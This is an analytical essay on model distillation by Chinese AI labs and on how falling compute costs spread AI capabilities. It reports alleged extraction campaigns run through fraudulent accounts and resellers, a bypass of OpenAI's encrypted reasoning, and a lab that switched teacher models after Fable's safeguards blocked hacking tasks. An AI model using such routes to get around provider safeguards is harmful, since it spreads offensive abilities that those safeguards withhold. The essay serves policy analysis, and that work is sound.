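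A distillation project can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

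### From Alpaca to R1

Stanford's Alpaca made the method famous in March 2023, ten days after the LLaMA leak. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers. Generating this data cost less than $500, and fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on it cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the Stanford team preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as text-davinci-003's.

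Such comparisons turned out to be misleading. In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reported tests of models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. People hired to rate these imitations found them competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of specific skills, the imitations closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless their training data contained many similar tasks. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models. These findings considerably weaken the evidence in Luke Sernau's Google memo, which cited Koala, a $100 chatbot that several of the same researchers had worked on.

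DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions from R1. Epoch AI compares the students with their teacher on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
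| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The largest student kept about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept about 19%. Comparing the largest student with R1's active parameters understates the difference in size, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The small students come much closer to R1 on MATH than on the other two tests, so a claim that a tiny model "matches" a large one may depend on the choice of test.

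DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher's solutions. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the student trained on R1's solutions. For a model of that size, copying R1 took less compute and produced better results.

The students of 2025 probably did better than those of 2023 for several reasons. R1's solutions contained the reasoning as well as the answer, there were 800,000 examples, and the base models were far stronger. The base models also account for most of the cost. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the usual rule gives

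6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or a little over 500 hours on one H100. At $2 an hour, that is about $1,100. But Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which for this student took about 4,500 times as much compute. Distillation brought out mathematical ability cheaply in a model that another company had made expensively.

### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, when it accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

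A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave the first large set of figures. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, data from the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

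MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's share was too small to have much effect on its next model. Interconnects estimated that the other two companies together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, the dataset for fine-tuning Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

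The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
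| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

In two weeks, DeepSeek allegedly made about 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had reported in February, which would be too many for a small experiment. But the number of requests is a poor guide to the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, and Z.ai used it largely to clean text it had already collected.

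Outsiders have not checked these counts. Even SCSP, a US policy group worried about distillation, describes such figures as the providers' allegations in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. But distillation clearly happens. Reuters found Chinese researchers describing it openly in their papers, including a team at Alibaba that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

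The US government has gone further than the companies. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (MeriTalk). In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use,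 including American ones.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the charge "political" or "reckless". They complained about the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds the copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, mocked the and timing the charge implied, noting that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days.

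Xian's dates slightly understate how long Moonshot had, because Anthropic had offered Fable 5 before switching it off in June. Even with a few more weeks, Moonshot would have had very little time, and Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September report does not support Kratsios on this point either. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it describes Z.ai as the company targeting Fable.

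The objection about dates does not refute the broader charge. Anthropic says Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models since before February, which left plenty of time to use them in K3.

OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September, and the dates it gave do not fit K3 well either. It first noticed a low level of suspicious activity on 1 July. By 24 and 25 July, after K3's launch, this had grown to 4,000 users sending 16,000 prompts, and by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. They had found a way to make the model write out reasoning that OpenAI normally encrypts. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity but gave no technical evidence (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). At most, the data could have helped Moonshot's later models.

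### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told the news agency that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The most direct way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model with and without distilled data. As CNAS points out, outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers that distillation must be valuable because several capable companies in a highly competitive market have put so much effort into it. This is a reasonable argument that distillation is useful, but it doesn't show that the companies would be far behind without it, since they would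 also use a shortcut that saved them only a few weeks.

Epoch AI roughly estimated from public models that an ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the R1 students' GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. Broader comparisons gave smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities by several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

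In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation made each chip four times as productive, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would have the equivalent of 40% of the leader's compute. The leader can also distil its own models, including unreleased ones, so only part of that benefit would narrow the gap.

Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. Producing them takes most of the computing power, so the developer needs its own chips. Lambert still expects distillation to help a lot when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

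Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, made a similar case in June 2026, arguing that distilled data mostly gives a model a "cold start" and that the large gains come later. R1's training method shows why a cold start helps. The model answers each problem 16 times, and it learns nothing from a problem if all 16 answers are wrong. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16. If a few worked examples raise its success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 81%, and reinforcement learning can improve the model from there.

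The developer can train its model without a teacher. It can let the model make thousands of attempts, keep the few that succeed and train on those, which takes more compute than distillation. It can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero was also trained without a teacher, although *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Millidge concludes that cutting Chinese companies off from American models would not slow them much.

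Both critics have a stake in this, because Olmo 3 and Zyphra's models also rely on distillation. But their technical point is sound, and it fits Epoch AI's estimate better than the US agencies' claim does. Distillation probably saves followers a good deal of compute and some months of work in fields that are new to them. They still need a strong base model and have to do their own reinforcement learning.

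### What copying implies for control

Distillation weakens control over how AI is used. Some of a closed model's abilities end up in open weights without its safeguards, because the distiller can leave refusals out of the training data.

Control over the frontier is different, because a company cannot copy an ability until somebody else has built it and offered it to customers. If the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, then American companies still largely set the pace. If Millidge is right that Chinese companies could do nearly as well without distillation, they would depend more on their own chips and engineers, and a government could still restrict the chips. Neither view shows that control over the frontier is lost.

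A student model can occasionally outperform its teacher. According to Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was for a time better than Claude Opus, the larger model from which Anthropic had distilled it. A developer that distills a competitor's model could also surpass it by adding enough reinforcement learning of its own, but it would then be doing and funding frontier research itself.

Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut chip controls, since Chinese developers can draw on abilities developed on American chips. Interconnects likewise describes paying for a closed model's answers as a much easier way to get more compute than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic disagrees, saying that distillation strengthens the case for the controls because copying at scale also needs advanced chips.

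Anthropic's argument is weak for the copying itself. Training a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro on all 400 billion tokens in Interconnects' upper estimate would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.2% of the compute for V4-Pro's main training run. Chip controls hardly limit that step, but they do limit training the base model beforehand and the reinforcement learning afterward.

### Abilities that the teacher withholds

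Distillation can copy only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of it. AISI and CAISI had turned off such filters on the American models for their tests, so they measured abilities that the public could hardly access.

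The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have put its effort into other skills. CNAS notes the same ambiguity about Chinese models generally. They do relatively well on science and programming, which may be easier to copy but are also the skills a company short of chips would develop first.

Z.ai's experience suggests that when one model's safeguards block distillation, a lab can switch to another model. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public records of software flaws and tried to get Fable to solve them. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai eventually gave up on it. Z.ai then used another American company's top model, with Claude Opus 4.6 mainly grading the answers, because Z.ai employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 came out within about two months of K3, and Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled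 Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos, which it gave only to selected customers. If the warning is right, Z.ai came close to a restricted model without copying it directly. A developer can do this because reinforcement learning works well on hacking challenges, where a program can check whether an attack worked. General reasoning ability may also carry over. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, models distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the training data had little to do with either. It has not published enough detail for others to judge how large the effect was. If it is large, filtering dangerous answers will only delay the spread of dangerous skills.

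### Cutting off the teacher

American companies have tried to make copying harder. Anthropic uses software that looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, and can ask users to prove their identity. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which makes worse training data than the original. Since Fable 5.1, new customers also cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. OpenAI banned the accounts it had caught in July and fixed the fault that exposed its encrypted reasoning. The US agencies recommend that companies change a model's responses when they suspect distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

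These measures make copying harder, but distillers have adapted to earlier ones. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. One company tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Account bans also don't stop distillers from buying transcripts from resellers, as SenseTime allegedly did. And when customers use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic may not see the requests, because Amazon promises not to share them with the developer.

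A company could stop most copying by offering its best model only through its own products, or only to customers it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Interconnects predicts that no leading company will soon stop selling general access through a programming interface, because that access is too important to the business. A company can keep an ability away from distillers as long as it is willing to forgo most of the customers for it and no competitor sells something similar. Governments could change that calculation by penalizing distillers or limiting sales.

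### Open models as teachers

No company can cut off access to a model whose weights are already public. A developer can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 and generate as much text to train on as its own chips allow, including the full chain of thought. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil them freely from that company's model. Companies in other countries can do the same.

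Open weights also make better methods available. Because the developer can see every probability the teacher produces, it can use the 2015 method as well as training on text. It can also use on-policy distillation, which Lambert says is becoming more important. In this method the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for token yₜ is

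log P(yₜ) − log Q(yₜ)

which is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of a single mark at the end. Some developers use several teachers, each strong in a different subject.

Lambert expects good open teacher models to make closed ones less important, and says the growing number of possible teachers weakens the claim that open models are merely copies of Claude or GPT. The availability of open teachers also limits what American companies can achieve by guarding their models. They can withhold the abilities that put them ahead of the best open model, but anyone with enough chips can already use that open model to teach its abilities to another.

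## Falling costs and what they do to the gap

The cost of building a given model falls every year, so more developers can afford to build it. Training a program to recognise photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. If language models follow the same path, thousands of developers will eventually be able to afford an ability that only a few companies can pay for today. By then, those few companies will probably have better models, because cheaper training also lets them build more capable ones with the same money.

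### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this idea into a simple model. If a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, the performance *p* of the resulting AI is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and it improves as researchers find better algorithms. When either improves, developers need less money to reach a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets better performance, which they call the performance effect.

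One hypothetical scenario involves a large company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller company, and an individual. "Capability X" appears in any model whose performance passes a certain threshold. At first, nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large company can train one first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company has models that perform far above the threshold.

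The leader's advantage shrinks if there is little left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little and anyone can match the best ones. But in direct contests, even a slim advantage can be worth a lot. A trading firm whose software is slightly faster than its rivals' can take profits that they miss.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency improvements, and that each can use only models it has trained itself. They relax these simplifying assumptions later in the paper.

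Leading AI developers are spending far more than they used to. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anyone whose budget grows more slowly falls further behind them in compute, even though each dollar buys more.

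Access to better methods is also unequal, but it is harder to say who benefits. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, while DeepSeek publishes its own, which anyone can copy, including the leaders. Secret methods also leak, or other people work them out. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release.

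Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT FutureTech, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. The paper concludes that innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for most of the past decade's gains in the efficiency of pre-training, the main training run. If so, a developer with a small budget gets only part of the benefit. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models.

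The assumption that developers can use only their own models fails when somebody publishes a model's weights. A person who could not have afforded to train a model with a given capability for another decade can then download one the same day. Pilz and colleagues recognised this and gave Llama 2 as an example. Open releases and distillation make abilities spread faster than training costs would suggest.

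### The price of using a model

Reports of AI getting cheaper often mix the cost of training a model, which determines who can build one, with the price of using a finished model, which determines how much work people can afford to give it.

The best-known recent figure is for the cost of using AI models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never got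 cheaper this quickly.

The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors force the price down.

The cause of a price drop matters for control, because a company that cuts its profit margin has not made the model any easier to build. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged, and found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so no seller can add much of a markup. After they also removed the effect of cheaper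 chips, the cost still fell threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

A lower price does not necessarily weaken control over use either. Both o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna are closed models, so OpenAI still controlled access after the price fell about 725-fold. In November 2025, though, open models were many of the best low- and mid-priced options on GPQA, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

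Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote much more text before answering. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles.

Control over scale weakens over time for any fixed level of ability. Running a million agents the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take around 100,000 H100 chips. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for the same work by two-thirds each year, about 11,000 chips would be enough after two years and about 1,200 after four. A government could easily overlook a data centre with 1,200 chips. Running a million copies of the newest model would still take a very large data centre.

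### The cost of training a model

Estimates of training efficiency vary far more than prices, partly because many companies don't disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Earlier studies, mostly of pre-training alone, gave central estimates from threefold to 20-fold a year. In one direct comparison, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

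Much of the improvement may come from better training data. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a model less than six years older, although their designs are not that different. Cleaner text and examples written by other models could explain part of the difference. Followers can also obtain both from a published model.

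*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of progress. Frontier efficiency is the extent to which better methods help the leaders make stronger models. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because followers know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model.

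To measure catch-up, Scher took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index and tracked over time the least compute anyone had used to reach each one. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One critic took this range as proof that the method was unreliable, and also suspected that a few inefficiently trained models, such as Grok 3, had distorted the results. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and got the same median, and the critic withdrew the objection about inefficient models. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

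Two of Alibaba's models show that a newer model can need less compute to train but cost more to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become about 40 times more efficient each year. But the newer model cost more to run because it reasoned at much greater length at a similar price per token, so higher costs for users offset some of the apparent saving in training.

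Cheaper chips add to these gains. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. If training efficiency also improves threefold a year, the cost of a given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year, and if it improves tenfold, about 15-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's guess that efficiency alone improves about fourfold a year.

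### When a home computer is enough

The home-computer delay is the time an open model running on hardware an ordinary person could buy takes to match the ability of a new frontier model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this delay at a year or less. A copy of the study on Longterm Wiki gives a range of 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500.

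The card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, which takes up about 20 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 70 times as much memory. Developers therefore have to get last year's frontier performance from a much smaller model, which they do partly by distilling larger ones.

Epoch AI warned that the real delay might be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. The estimate is also more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes open models that run on personal computers as accessible to billions of people, but far fewer people own a card like this.

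Even so, the estimate matters for control over use. Governments can put pressure on companies that host open models, but they would struggle even to find someone who runs one at home without an internet connection. If the delay is about a year, pressure on hosts works for only about a year at any given level of ability. However, a home computer can run only a few copies at once, so its owner cannot use it to run a large number of agents.

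### A worked example

Pilz and colleagues' two effects are easier to see with numbers. These assumptions are illustrative:

- Training a model with some ability costs $100 million today.
- The cost of training that ability falls fourfold a year.
- A small developer has $1 million to spend each year.
- The frontier developer spends $100 million today and triples its spending every year.
- Both pay the same price for compute.

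The small developer can afford the ability when the cost has fallen 100-fold. This takes *t* years, where 4^*t* = 100, so

*t* = ln(100) / ln(4) ≈ 3.3 years.

By then, the frontier developer is spending about $3.8 billion. It began with 100 times as much compute as the small developer and now has

100 × 3^3.32 ≈ 3,800 times as much.

So the small developer has gained the ability and also fallen much further behind.

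The assumed fall in cost is close to the low estimate of 4.5-fold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, the small developer would need only two years, and the frontier developer's lead in compute would be 900-fold. Faster progress brings the ability within reach sooner and leaves less time for the difference in spending to grow.

Returns to compute diminish, so a 3,800-fold lead in compute does not make the leader's model 3,800 times better. A common approximation is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability, so the lead grows from 2 tenfold steps to about 3.6. Spending also cannot keep tripling forever. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and if that tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion within three years. If frontier spending levelled off, the ratio would stop growing, but it would shrink only if smaller developers increased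 their budgets.

### A rough formula for the lag

The small developer in this example had a hundredth of the leader's money, but the companies that publish the best open models are much closer to the leader. Another simple calculation shows how a difference in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, might translate into a lag.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. A follower has *R* times less compute, but copying makes each unit of it *D* times as productive. The follower's effective compute is then *R*/*D* times smaller than the leader's. The leader was at the follower's present level *L* years ago, where *G*^*L* = *R*/*D*. Therefore

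*L* = ln(*R*/*D*) / ln(*G*)

Epoch AI's rough figure for the compute gap gives *R* = 10. Setting *D* = 4 is in line with its tentative guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving. Epoch AI also reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency at the frontier also improves 2.4-fold a year, *G* is 12, and the lag would be about 11 months without copying and about four with it.

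| Compute ratio *R* | Saving from copying *D* | Yearly growth *G* | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 3 |

The four-month result is only an illustration. It is close to the measured lag of open models, but that doesn't confirm the formula, because other reasonable inputs give anything from three months to more than a year. Efficiency estimates based on catch-up, like Scher's, already include some of the benefit of distillation, so using one of them for *G* and also setting *D* to 4 would count that benefit twice.

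The formula also assumes that *R* stays constant and that ability depends only on effective compute. It gives a lag of zero when *D* equals *R*, which is unrealistic because a follower cannot copy a model before it exists. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method immediately would have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

Still, the formula helps separate two ways of shortening the lag. If *G* rises from 12 to 50 while *R* and *D* stay the same, the lag falls from about four months to three, but the leader still has two and a half times as much effective compute as the follower. To narrow that difference, the follower has to get more chips or make better use of them than the leader does. Chip controls and measures against distillation are meant to prevent this by raising *R* or lowering *D*.

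### Which abilities stay scarce

Cost alone cannot keep a particular ability scarce for long. If training a model with that ability costs $100 million today, the few companies that can afford it may agree to withhold it. After a few years of falling costs, hundreds or thousands of organisations could build such a model, and any of them could publish the weights. This is the strongest part of the argument that control is already lost, and it would apply even if every company now publishing open models stopped.

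The most capable models at any given time can remain scarce, because the leaders benefit from the same savings as everyone else. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, since frontier models are getting cheaper as well as smarter. This argument works well for competition for customers but is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal with a good enough model can use it even if OpenAI sells a better one for less.

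Serious harm may require only a fixed level of ability. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each, and the open model GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. A criminal gang could easily afford either. If current open models can already do a dangerous job, limiting the release of later ones will not undo that.

Some dangerous AI tools may never be expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues note that the first version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. One H100 could do that computation in about three days. They worry that similar biological design tools could help people develop weapons, and limits on the largest training runs would not cover these tools.

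How much the leaders' advantage helps depends on whether they can use it for defence. In hacking, they can use their head start to repair flaws, but defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an excellent protein model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Against a threat like that, the best model mainly gives the leaders advance warning.

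The length of the warning depends on how an ability spreads. Epoch AI raises the possibility that novices will be able to train a model capable of helping them make biological weapons "shortly after" the first one appears. If the first cost $100 million to train, the cost would take about three and a half years to fall to $10,000 at 15-fold a year, or more than six and a half years at fourfold. An open release could give someone with $10,000 the same ability within months.

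## The compute needed to build and run the strongest models

Falling costs bring last year's abilities within reach of more developers, while the companies with the strongest models keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and the other half for research, which covers both the final training runs that produce its models and the preceding experiments.

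### Final training runs

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its general index of ability. The last column below shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish each training run in 90 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 1,350 |
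| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | 1,900 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | 10,600 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 21,200 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 161,000 |

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The chip counts are probably too low, because chips run much less efficiently during reinforcement learning, where most of the time is spent generating text.

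Using 1,900 H100 chips for 90 days costs about $8 million at $2 an hour per chip. A well-funded start-up could pay that, and a government could easily overlook that many chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million and need one of the largest data centres in the world.

Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 six months later, so it could use newer methods and learn from other companies' models. But GPT-5 came out within a month of Grok 4 and scored higher with less than a seventh of the estimated compute. The scores' margins of error overlap, so Grok 4 may have been the better model, though not by much. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people suspect that xAI, Grok's developer, lacked the improved training methods its competitors were using.

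Newer figures are scarce. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, and it had no estimate for closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some developer has probably trained a larger model since Grok 4, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

For Kimi K3, a rough calculation is possible. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters per token. If Moonshot used 33 trillion training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the usual rule gives

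6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about 6,600 H100s for 90 days. That is three and a half times the compute for Kimi K2.5 but only a third of the estimate for GPT-5, a model from the previous year. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also credits the new design with using compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2.

So far, the cost of the final training run has not stopped determined companies from following the leaders. If only the final run mattered, dozens of companies could compete at the frontier.

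### Experiments

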